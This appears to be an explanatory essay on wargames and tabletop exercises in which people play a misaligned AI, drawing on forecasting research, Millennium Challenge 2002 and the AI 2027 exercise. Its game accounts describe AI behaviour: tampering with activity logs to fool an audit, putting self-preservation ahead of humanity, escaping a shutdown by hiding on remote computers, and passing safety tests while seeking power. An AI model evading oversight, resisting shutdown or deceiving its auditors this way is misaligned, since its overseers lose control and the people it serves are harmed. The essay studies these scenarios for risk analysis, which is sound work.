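# Role-playing a misaligned AI in wargames and tabletop exercises

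## What it means to play the adversary

In some crisis exercises, one participant plays an AI system whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, describes playing this role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people sat around a conference table, including people playing the President of the United States, the chief of staff and the entire AI safety community. The organisers had Adler roll dice to determine what the AI valued. The result was an AI that was not evil, but that would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. Adler did not share those priorities but had to make plans that served them.

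Wargaming is much older than the role of a misaligned AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces modern wargaming to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for simulating manoeuvres. Most armed forces have since used some version of it, as have businesses, emergency services and humanitarian organisations. Exercises about AI take most of their vocabulary from these users.

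### The parts of an exercise

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides and see the consequences. Definitions vary somewhat. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* applies the term only to games in which people make the decisions. If an automated system makes them, the activity counts as computer-assisted analysis. By that definition, a game in which language models play every part is not a wargame.

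Emergency planners rely on tabletop exercises, which are discussions where people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding scenario. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from the US federal disaster agency, distinguishes a basic version, where the scenario stays fixed while the players talk through a list of problems, from a more advanced one, where messages arrive and change the situation. Neither version requires an opponent, since a disaster such as a flood has no goals for someone to act out. Exercises about an AI with its own goals tend to be hybrids, in which people sit and talk as they would in a tabletop exercise while somebody or something works against them as in a wargame.

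In a wargame, the red cell is the player or team that thinks and acts as the adversary. It is easy to confuse with a red team, which the glossary *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms* defines as a group of experts who look for weaknesses in plans, concepts and ideas.

The umpire, whom many organisers call a facilitator or game master, decides the results of the players' moves. An umpire can rule from expert judgement, let the players agree on the likely result, run a computer model or apply fixed rules. According to the Naval Postgraduate School in California, the rules in discussion-based games may be so imprecise that the umpire has considerable latitude to apply common sense.

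An inject is a piece of scripted news that the organisers introduce during an exercise, such as a phone call or a newspaper report. NACCHO, the association of American county and city health officials, describes a master list of injects in chronological order. The people running the exercise work through the list so that the players face every situation they came to practise.

A small exercise might have three players: the head of an AI company, a national security adviser, and the AI player, who decides what the AI does. The umpire tells them that it is next spring and the company's newest model does most of its research. Each player then gets a private card, and the AI player's card says to keep the current version of itself running. The turn opens with an inject, an email from an engineer who has found gaps in the model's activity logs. After twenty minutes of argument, the company head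 orders an audit and says nothing in public, while the adviser asks for a daily report. The AI player, who has heard all this, passes the umpire a note saying that the AI will alter the logs again so that the audit finds nothing. Because auditors are already looking, the umpire gives this a one in three chance of working, which means rolling a five or a six on a die. The roll is a three. The umpire announces that the auditors have found fresh tampering but does not say who did it, and the next turn starts from there.

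Much of that turn depended on the figure of one in three, which the umpire made up. The UK Ministry of Defence warns against umpires who become a "dominant player" in their own game. The warning is quite relevant to an exercise about machines more capable than any that now exist, because the umpire has little except judgement to go on.

### Why somebody has to play the enemy

Having someone play the enemy can reveal moves that a committee might miss if it only discussed what an enemy might do, though the discussion would be cheaper. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, explained why in a 1987 essay that Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. He granted that the obvious attractions of games, such as the way they hold people's attention, give no reason in principle why ordinary analysis could not reach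 the same results. But nobody, however rigorous, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent played by another person wants something different, notices different openings, and makes moves that the first player then has to answer. In 1912, William McCarty Little of the US Navy also attributed the power of wargames to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

There is also an institutional reason to assign someone to play the adversary. In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of advice written for CIA analysts, Richards Heuer (1999) gives the example of an official who runs an American facility overseas and fears a terrorist attack. The normal response is a staff review of the existing security, but the people responsible for that security want it found satisfactory and may press for that answer. If the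 official instead tells one person to plan the attack, finding weaknesses becomes that person's assignment, and nobody can complain about the embarrassment. Heuer counts this as role-playing only if the analyst acts out the part while other people act theirs. Trying to imagine how a foreign leader will react is not enough to break the usual habits of thought.

Red cells worry most about mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary shares one's own reasoning and values. Heuer gives an example from 1977, when American intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts, particularly those who knew least about South Africa, dismissed the evidence because they thought the country had no enemy against whom a nuclear bomb would be useful. They were judging South Africa's interests from an American perspective rather than from its government's.

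Heuer counts the phrase "if I were a Russian intelligence officer" as mirror-imaging, which is in slight tension with the advice to play roles, because an American who plays a Russian general is in effect saying "if I were a Russian general." Acting the part may loosen old habits, but it adds no knowledge of Russia, and players drawn from one's own side can carry that side's assumptions into the role. Researchers have tested whether role-players predict real opponents any better than people who merely think about them.

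### What a game can yield

The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which ran wargames on convoy defence from 1942 to 1945, is one of the best examples of the value of playing the enemy. Players commanding the escort ships watched the game through a screen that restricted their view, and could not see the U-boats' tracks. In its first games, the unit studied how a U-boat could best approach a convoy at night. The results suggested, correctly, that the submarines were slipping in among the supply ships and using them as cover rather than firing from outside the convoy. The unit had two advantages, however, because everybody knew what a U-boat captain wanted and the unit could soon check its guess against events at sea.

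Games also turn up options that people had overlooked. *A focus on gaming for research*, a brochure from the American research institute RAND, credits a 1961 RAND game with the idea of the hotline between the US President and the Soviet leader. The brochure isn't a neutral source, but the example fits Schelling's argument well, because the need for a direct line becomes obvious once somebody has had to manage a crisis without one.

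Exercises about AI have also produced surprises. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes one that its writer took part in, held in Washington and based on AI 2027, a published forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. When the AI went conspicuously rogue, the players shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers, as most people would recommend, but they still lost. The lockdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The exercise was useful for drawing attention to the delay between deciding on a shutdown and completing one. The defeat itself is weaker evidence, because it rested on the players' agreement, when they took stock at the end, that the escaped AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone.

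The most dependable product of a game is probably the players' reasons for their decisions. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) treat wargames as a way to draw out human judgement in situations with little or no real-world data, most clearly nuclear war between states. They care less about what a player decides than about how and why, such as which intelligence the player discounted or whether being in a team made the player more aggressive. They therefore regard the debrief, where players explain their decisions after the game, as essential to the analysis.

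A wargame can illustrate that an outcome is plausible, in the UK Ministry of Defence's terms, but it cannot show that the outcome is probable. Players' choices and dice rolls vary from one run to the next, so a single run can teach a false lesson. Running the game several times with different people makes the lessons more reliable, but it still does not establish how likely an outcome is. If the AI beats the humans in six games out of ten, that result reflects who played, what the umpire thought an AI could do, and how the organisers wrote the opening scenario. The scenario can be heavily biased. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an article from a Washington think tank, criticises designers of military games for selecting the worst terrain and the scariest enemy, so that "all roads lead to war". The exercise Adler joined took its pace of AI progress from AI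 2027, so it could not show whether that pace is likely.

Even a long series of games may not anticipate everything an adversary does. Admiral Chester Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that its games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. He was complimenting his hosts and may have overstated their record, but the one tactic he said they missed depended on pilots who would fly to certain death.

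### Misaligned AIs and rogue labs

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. It need not be malicious or malfunctioning. Developers shape an AI's behaviour largely through training, and Adler, like many other researchers, believes nobody yet knows how to make the resulting system behave as its developers want. With luck, a powerful AI might share human values, but it might instead competently pursue different ones. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) recounts one ending of AI 2027, in which the fictional company OpenBrain learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down.

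Misalignment differs from misuse, where an AI does what its user asks and the user is the problem. Players can quickly confuse the two. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's account of testing a game called The Endgame in Berkeley, reports that some testers could not tell whether the team named "The AI" was an independent superintelligence or a group of criminals with hacked models. The two call for quite different play, because criminals have human motives and can be bribed or arrested.

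A rogue lab is an AI company that hides dangers, breaks rules or races ahead against the public interest. The adversary in this case is human, though nobody in the company needs to intend harm. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) covers Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as government leaders and company executives. Its designers have been refining it since 2019. The games support a common worry that runaway competition will push companies to use unsafe technology recklessly. A player can understand that pressure by experiencing it. A rogue lab and a misaligned AI can also appear in the same exercise, most obviously when a company discovers that its best model is misaligned and hides it.

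### Three ways to represent a misaligned AI

The most direct way to represent a misaligned AI is to have a person play it, as Adler did, or a group, as in The Endgame, where three people shared the part. Some organisers add a goal draw, which sets the AI's goals at random, so that the AI player cannot pick a favourite villain and the other players cannot be sure which goals the AI has. A human player can respond to a plan that nobody foresaw and explain the response in the debrief.

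A language model can also play the adversary in place of a person. This was first proposed for games in which the adversary is human. CSIS points out that the best players are busy and expensive to fly in, and that Chinese or Russian players with government connections are even harder to get, whereas a model trained on suitable material is always available. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game about an Arctic crisis in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI playing Russia. According to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the organisers wanted an opponent whose specific actions reflected a single national purpose over time. The AI applied coherent pressure across several domains but had trouble with the psychology of leaders. Panda and Reddie object that games between language models provide data about language models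 and not about the humans who fight wars. That objection is weaker when the adversary is supposed to be an AI, although a model that plays a misaligned AI on request is still playing a part.

The remaining option is to script the AI, so that it appears only through injects and nobody decides its moves during play. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists scripted injects beside the red cell as a source of difficulty for players, and notes that they give the organisers more control. Every group can face the same events, which makes groups easier to compare. But the AI cannot react to a clever move unless the scriptwriters expected it, and Schelling's point that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them applies to scriptwriters too. An exercise without an AI player can still frighten people. At Red Horizon 2018, a crisis exercise for senior leaders, the four teams were the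 United States, China, Russia and NATO. The Davis Center's *Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon* describes an AI incident that brought the American team close to nuclear war while the other three teams kept negotiating, unaware of it until the debrief.

All three methods face two difficulties. A misaligned AI may want things that no player, and perhaps no human, has ever wanted. It may also be far more capable than everyone at the table, including the person playing it. Adler conceded that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans.

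## How well people predict human opponents by role-playing them

Nobody can yet check whether a player has portrayed a superintelligent AI correctly, but researchers can check how well people portray other people. They take a real dispute, disguise the names, ask volunteers to act it out, and compare the volunteers' decision with the one the real parties reached. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reported a large experiment of this kind. It compared role-playing with predictions by game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, and with unaided judgement, which here means reading about a dispute and picking the most likely outcome. Much of Green's data came from earlier studies by another forecasting researcher, J. Scott Armstrong.

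### Acting out disputes with known endings

One of Green's six disputes was a nurses' strike over pay. In each group of five volunteers, two played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. They each read about their own role before reading about the dispute. They wore name badges, could hold private meetings, and had to accept the mediator's services if they had not agreed after half an hour. Most groups took between 45 minutes and an hour, and then marked their decision on a list of possible outcomes.

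The game theorists and the unaided judges worked from the same descriptions and lists. Green emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 sent predictions. Nearly all the other participants were people who happened to be available, mostly university students, with no special knowledge of the disputes.

The role-playing groups were right 64% of the time on average across the six disputes, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for the unaided judges. Picking at random from the lists would have been right 27% of the time. These figures come from 158 role-play forecasts by 933 players, 99 forecasts by the game theorists and 207 forecasts by 290 unaided judges.

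Nearly all of the game theorists' lead over the unaided judges came from one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a disputed product. The game theorists got 84% of those forecasts right, compared with 76% for the role-players. But nobody played the consumers, so the role-players had no opponent to respond to, and Green later dropped the case for that reason.

Critics suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theory better, so *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight disputes that involved two sides.

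| Dispute | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker's proposal to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telecoms company's bid for a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
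| Steel managers, over investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her employer, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-playing was the most accurate method in every row. Its best result was for the Euphrates dispute of 1975, when Iraq was threatening to bomb a Syrian dam and both countries were massing troops. The students did not know which governments they were playing, but nine groups out of ten chose the actual outcome, in which Syria released more water.

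Role-playing did worst in the case of the Dutch artists, whose government gave in to their demands. Only four of the fourteen groups predicted that, although nine others chose something similar. Role-playing still beat the alternatives, but most role-players failed to predict the outcome, as did almost everyone else.

A single role-play was wrong almost four times in ten, but when Green took the most common decision among all the groups that had played a dispute, he was right about seven of the eight disputes. The most common prediction among the game theorists was right about only three.

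Most people don't expect these results. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, business school alumni and conflict managers, how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for students acting out the dispute. Green also describes a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played the managers of rival generators before a new market opened. The behaviour in the role-play conflicted so strongly with the executives' beliefs that they ignored it. The company's trading manager later said the exercise "had already foretold the future".

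### Thinking about a role and acting it out

A role-play takes a room, several people and an hour or so. Imagining being in the opponent's position, as negotiators and officers are often told to do, is much easier and takes only one person. In *Role thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested that advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

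The most likely explanation is that someone working alone has to imagine too many people at once. To predict the outcome of the nurses' dispute, they have to guess what the union will demand, how management will react, what management will offer in return, and whether the nurses will find that offer insulting. A mistake at any step carries through to the end. A player in a group only has to decide how to respond to what the other side has just said, because people with different goals make the other decisions.

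Taking a side also changes how people read the evidence. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, who gave all participants the same briefing on a legal dispute but told half to act as the complainant's lawyer and half as the defendant's. The two groups gave different estimates of a fair judgement. Real lawyers presumably have the same bias, so a role-play reproduces it, whereas a detached reader would leave it out. Armstrong had found in earlier work that people who only read the role descriptions predicted no better than people who didn't read them.

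It is less clear which part of acting out a conflict makes the predictions more accurate. The groups contained more people than the comparison conditions, and they usually spent longer on the problem. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's thesis, offers some evidence that the number of people isn't the explanation, because collaboration between forecasters made no apparent difference to their accuracy. The thesis also tested reasoning from similar past conflicts, which gave the right prediction 45% of the time. For anyone who can't assemble a group of role-players, that method is probably a better first choice than empathy.

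### How far to trust the results

The most serious limitation for wargame designers is that participants chose from a short list of outcomes, and for six of the eight disputes someone wrote that list after the conflict had ended. The experiments therefore show that role-players are good at picking the actual outcome from a list, but not that they can come up with a move nobody listed, which is a large part of what a red cell is for.

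Matching a complicated outcome to one of the listed options also took some judgement. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from zero to ten, and for three of the disputes most of them thought no option fully described what had happened. The role-players' forecasts still scored higher on usefulness than the game theorists', with an average of 6.6 compared with 4.3. Random choice would have scored 4.1.

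The comparison is less fair to game theory than to role-playing. Green found no evidence that the 21 volunteers had built formal models, and they reported spending an average of under 40 minutes on each case. Volunteers who had more experience or took longer did no better. Role-playing therefore beat the quick opinions of game theorists. This result is still useful because a busy official is likely to get only a quick opinion from an expert.

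Armstrong, in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), judged the first study competent and said that forecasting research seldom finds such large improvements. He was not a neutral judge, because he had supplied much of the data. Other commentators raised objections, and Green, in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), replied that none of them threatened the conclusion. In 2005 Green could find no comparable research apart from his own and Armstrong's, and the 2011 study was also by the two of them. The gap between 60% and 30% is too large and too consistent to dismiss, but the evidence for role-playing would be much stronger if researchers with no stake in the method had found the same gap.

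### Millennium Challenge 2002

Green's volunteers could play a dispute through to whatever end they reached, but in a military exercise the umpires can overrule the red cell. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, which cost $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes an experiment with more than 13,500 personnel that mixed computer simulation with live forces. It assessed "rapid decisive operations", the concept that better information would let American forces win quickly.

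*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account of the exercise, drawing on interviews with most of the senior officials. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded a red cell of 90 people who played a Gulf country resembling Iraq or Iran in a scenario set in 2007. The American side, called Blue, had 350 people. General Buck Kernan, who ran Joint Forces Command, had promised "free play" in which Red could win.

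Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. When the fleet entered the Gulf, Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the ships. The simultaneous attacks overwhelmed the fleet's defences, and within about ten minutes Red had sunk 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

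Paratroopers and marines were waiting at real bases to practise a landing, and they were available for only 36 hours. The landing could not go ahead without a fleet, so Kernan told the umpires to refloat the ships.

In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) describes what followed. The umpires recorded only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. They reached that number by working back from the fewest losses that would let Blue carry on. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. The umpires made Red expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them, and told Red's troops on two islands to surrender because Blue did not have enough force to take all four. When Blue's sensors failed to find the Red commander, the umpires scripted his location each day until his planned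 death on 9 August. Van Riper had stepped down by then and was serving as an adviser. The Pentagon classified his report and, according to the National Security Archive (2024), took eleven years to answer the request that led to its partial release.

People still disagree about what the restart meant. Van Riper thought that it made the result "preordained" and that the exercise could not support any claim about the concepts. Kernan defended it in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), arguing that this was an experiment, that no exercise can leave its opposing force unconstrained, and that live troops cannot be reset as easily as icons on a screen. People also disputed whether the attack was realistic. According to Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, an adjudicator ruled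 that it "wouldn't have happened" in a real war.

Refloating the ships was reasonable in itself. Congress had required live forces, and the organisers could have recorded the defeat, restarted and learned from both halves. But Gary Anderson, who served on the red team, and Dave Dilegge write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the umpires restored the fleet several times and took capabilities away from Red each time. The umpires had promised to note the earlier results in the analysis and did not. Officials then announced that the exercise had validated the concepts. Van Riper was right about the scripting. Joint Forces Command admitted in its final report, in a passage that Zenko quotes, that "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory.

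His victory doesn't establish how a real war would go, because it came from a single run of an imperfect simulation. One flaw left Blue's missiles unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, but when an expert recounted the losses without those hits, only one of the lost ships survived. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026) argues that the war that began in February 2026 vindicated him. Van Riper anticipated Iran's style of command better than the opening of the war. Iran's provincial commands had authority to launch attacks without further orders, much as he had relied on couriers and general instructions instead of radio. But the war began with American and Israeli strikes that destroyed most of Iran's conventional navy before it could leave port.

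The organisers also dismissed some of Van Riper's moves because they thought the commander he was playing would not make them. Kernan told him, "You are playing out of character." When Van Riper proposed using nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland, the exercise director refused, saying it did not fit the commander's "persona". Van Riper replied in his report that the command's own specialists had written the persona he was using, and that it clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons.

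The umpires' intelligence staff also had trouble thinking like Red. They assumed that once Blue had bombed Red's communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper had planned to use couriers and signal lights instead. The staff gave up their assumption, which he called mirror-imaging, only after detailed briefings.

Rules can also restrict a red cell before play begins. Gigi (2026), in *Why the Enemy Is the Hardest Role in a Wargame*, describes running *Hedgemony*, a RAND game that gives the players of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran scripted cards so that the American side learns its lessons on time. The red players yawned through much of the session and complained in the debrief that they could not represent their countries properly.

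### What a human red cell draws on

An argument about whether a move is in character needs some evidence of what the character is like. For a human adversary there is usually quite a lot:

- The adversary's language lets a player follow what officials tell their own public, which may differ from what they tell foreigners.
- Doctrine, in the form of manuals and training, sets out how the other side expects to fight.
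- Past behaviour shows what the same leaders or institutions did in earlier crises.
- Captured documents contain plans and arguments that nobody wrote for outsiders to read.
- Defectors can answer questions, though they may have their own reasons for the answers they give.
- A shared human psychology allows players to consult their own reactions, since the adversary also gets frightened and tired and dislikes humiliation.

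Millennium Challenge used several of these. Van Riper's team had the written persona and had to supply detailed evidence for every capability it wanted. Van Riper had also spent his career in the American armed forces, as no real enemy would have, and some of his success probably came from knowing Blue unusually well.

Green's and Armstrong's role-players had almost none of this material. They needed no foreign language, studied no doctrine, and had no captured documents or defectors. All they knew about past behaviour came from the description of the dispute. Informed observers had already done some of the intelligence work in writing those descriptions, in two cases after talking to the people involved. Beyond that, the players relied on shared human psychology and a general idea of how employers, unions and governments behave.

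Matching the players to their parts made little visible difference. In eight of the seventeen groups in the steel case, Green gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people good with numbers. Five of those eight groups predicted the decision correctly, as did five of the other nine. The students did well because a union negotiator, or even a military dictator short of water, was enough like them that their own reactions were a fair guide. Someone playing an AI cannot count on that resemblance and would need some other basis for predicting how it would react.

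## The AI Futures Project exercise: one player as the AI

The exercise Adler joined comes from the AI Futures Project, the American nonprofit that published the forecast AI 2027. The organisers give the person playing the AI a randomly chosen set of goals, and the player has to work out what an AI with those goals would do, without captured documents or defectors to consult. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, was running an early version of the exercise in November 2024, a few months before the forecast came out, and local groups have since run their own.

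More than 200people, including experts and policymakers, have taken part in the exercise, according to SHRM, the American association for human resources managers. That would be about seventeen games if each had a dozen players, as Adler's did. Detailed accounts exist for only a few of the games.

### How a session runs

Players mostly learn the rules by playing. When the organisers advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, one reader asked for a write-up of the exercise because the public summary had "precious little mechanical information". The clearest outline is the event page *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance.

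A session in Montréal lasts three to four hours. Participants play the US government, China, the press and public, the leadership of a leading American AI company, the company's safety team, and the AIs. Everyone is supposed to act as their character realistically would, given what that character knows and wants, because the aim is to build the most plausible future the group can.

The umpire, called "Reality", plays everyone in the world who has no player, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A session fits six to eight turns at most, so the story spans between six months and two years.

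The AI improves during the game much faster than any human character. In Adler's session it became more capable every round, including at training still more powerful AIs. The person playing the AI doesn't become more capable, so the AI's improvement presumably means that the player can attempt more ambitious things and that the umpire lets more of them succeed.

The starting point has moved over time. The 2024 version was about 2026. *ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page from a Munich group called Parzival's, quotes the organisers' description of a later version that begins in April 2027. By then in the scenario, an American company has built an AI that outperforms any human programmer, and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose that moment because it was the last point in their forecast that felt at all robust. They thought governments were unlikely to intervene in a big way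 before then but would consider extreme moves afterwards. The Montréal session starts in January 2028, with an AI that can do the work of a remote employee.

Local groups also change the pace. The Munich players spent ten minutes on each month, and their roles included Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, the National Security Agency and *The New York Times*. The same group's *AI Endgame Simulation Game* kept that pace for a second session. These turns were as short as the quickest in Montréal, but the players could react every month, so an AI had less game time to act before somebody could respond.

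The organisers say that most games end with superintelligence being developed, cyberattacks always happen, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war. Some of this follows from the set-up. The forecast sets the pace of progress, so superintelligence will arrive unless the players stop it, and a game that opens just after China has stolen the most valuable software in the world is likely to include more hacking. The wars are more informative because the players had to choose them.

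### The goal draw

In the goal draw, according to Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher who has played the exercise twice, the AI player draws from a distribution that contains misaligned goals, aligned goals and combinations of the two. Players have reported quite different results:

- In one of the 2024 games the AI cared about something close to true morality.
- Adler's AI would do right by humanity unless that threatened its own survival.
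- In one of Kwa's games the AI sought power, but within ethical limits, and it also wanted to follow its developer's written rules.
- Another AI combined loyalty to its developer's rules with short-sighted reward hacking, which means collecting whatever its training rewards, whether or not that is what the trainers wanted.

None of these is a conventional villain, and most people would probably not have invented them if the organisers had just asked for a misaligned AI. Adler's result, for example, was an AI that puts its own survival first only when it has to choose. Such an AI can be helpful for most of the game, and has good reason to be, because that keeps anyone from wanting to switch it off. The other players would see much the same behaviour from an aligned AI.

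The draw is also meant to create that uncertainty. If everyone knew that the AI was hostile, the sensible policy would be to shut it down in the first turn. Because it might be aligned, shutting it down might lose the best available outcome, so the human players have to look for evidence of whether it is.

The quality of the draw depends on which goals someone chose to include and how likely they made each one, and researchers disagree about both. One player, whose AI had drawn the developer's rules plus reward hacking, thought that this mix was optimistic and made the game unrealistic. The odds matter more because, in at least one game, a player thought that the draw had decided the ending.

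### Two games at The Curve

That game took place in November 2024 at The Curve, a Berkeley conference that brought together people worried about AI and people who disagreed with them. Two groups played Kokotajlo's exercise. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, played the AIs in one group, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, played OpenAI.

Mowshowitz understood his role as acting the way Sam Altman would. He gave the company's alignment team roughly what it insisted on and took its warnings seriously, but did no more than that because he doubted that Altman would. When the company tried to raise its concerns with the President, the woman playing Donald Trump was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. Later the government merged the American AI companies into one project, and Altman fought for control of it. The umpire rolled a die to settle the struggle. Altman lost,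 and Mowshowitz ended up playing Elon Musk.

The game ended well. Mowshowitz credited the goal draw, which had given the AIs values close to what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought harder. He thought misaligned AIs were far more likely in such a scenario, and believed that with such AIs the game would have ended badly. The players agreed to a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work, and misaligned AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one.

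The human players could still ruin their good luck, and Mowshowitz came away thinking that this deserves more attention. If AIs sometimes turn out well without heroic effort, avoiding a war or a disastrous power grab matters a lot, because either could spoil an otherwise safe future. If they almost never do, careful management achieves little, and people need to change course or stop. How to divide effort between these approaches therefore depends on how often AIs turn out aligned by default. The game can't show this, because the organisers based the dice odds on their own estimate. Players who see that they can no longer win might also try to lose less badly, for instance by preventing the AI from being spiteful or prone to fighting other AIs, although it is hard to tell in advance which defeats are the worst.

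The President's failure to respond to the warning is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz enjoyed it as realistic, and real presidents do get distracted. But a real president has a staff and several months to read a warning, while this one was a single player with about half an hour. Some of the neglect of safety in these games may come from the time limit.

Mowshowitz also heard that the only group with something like a national security background to have played by then had a game that was hopeful in key ways. This is a second-hand account of one game, but it suggests that the gloomier endings may partly reflect who usually plays. The Montréal organisers recommend that participants read AI 2027 first, which would push every group towards the same expectations.

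### An AI that wants to survive

Adler's account appeared in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* on 24 June 2025, with the subtitle "My afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence". A facilitator from the AI 2027 team ran the game, and the players drew on experience in fields such as AI and national security. They hoped to steer events to a peaceful ending, or at least learn something if they failed.

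Adler was already familiar with the subject the dice selected. Less than two weeks before the account came out, Adler had asked in the same newsletter whether ChatGPT would risk a user's life to avoid being shut down, and had warned about AIs with a survival instinct. This familiarity was probably an advantage, since a player who has thought about self-preservation will see more ways to pursue it. It also means the AI's behaviour drew on one researcher's existing picture of how such an AI would act.

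The goal leaves much for the player to interpret. Adler was playing an AI that grew steadily better at training more powerful AIs, and an AI that puts its own survival first has to decide whether a more powerful successor counts as itself. Building the successor is the AI's best available protection if it does, but otherwise the AI would be building its own replacement. The dice don't determine the answer, so two players with the same roll could reasonably play it in opposite ways.

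### Plan A and Optimal China

Kwa's two games had similar rules but different assumptions about which government understood the danger. In the first, the American government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than Kwa expects the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. This premise was close to the organisers' own advice. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a "Plan A" in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, though it does not predict that this will happen.

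The humans won the Plan A game easily because the pause held. The AIs easily won the second game, called "Optimal China", in which China was the worried and competent player. China regarded both human extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable, while the other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to.

Kwa attributes the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States would probably win the race and accept some risk that its own AIs would take over, while China would probably lose and face the same risk. So when the United States proposes a pause, China will accept almost any terms that give it a share of the future. In the Plan A game, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes a pause, it has nothing to offer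 an American government that is ahead and not worried. China's position would be weak even if it put all its resources into catching up on computing power and led on safety.

This reasoning is plausible, but it would be just as plausible without the game. The two results add less than they seem to, because each kind of game was played only once and the goal draw could have come out differently in either. Kokotajlo thought that China had played too cautiously in the second game and might have done better by pressing for a deal early on, and he wanted to try the scenario again. The scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. In the Plan A game, the organisers gave the humans an American government willing and able to lead a pause. That may be the hardest thing to get in reality, and the game did not cover how a country might get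 it. The victory suggests that such a government could succeed, at least in the judgement of the participants.

At one point in Optimal China, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and, with them, much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, then mattered more because its output was larger relative to what remained. Suppose that the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds three a month. If an attack destroys 80 of those units, a month of Taiwanese production goes from 3% of the world's stock to 15%. Kwa points out that the same thing could happen without an attack if somebody invented a much more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip. Old chips would lose much of their value, and whoever could make the new ones would gain enormously.

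The American companies' safety tests failed in this game as well. The AI wanted power but had ethical limits, and it passed because the tests mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour that those limits already ruled out. The AI player and the umpire decided what the tests would catch, so the failure does not show how well real tests work. But it led Kwa to worry that researchers have few good ways to test whether a real model seeks power or manipulates people, because it is hard to build a realistic situation in which a model could do either.

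### AIs that refuse to build their successors

In AI 2027, AIs speed up progress by building better AIs. The organisers recall one game in which every AI was misaligned and the AIs more or less refused to do this, because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences. The AIs faced the same problem as their human developers and were more cautious about it.

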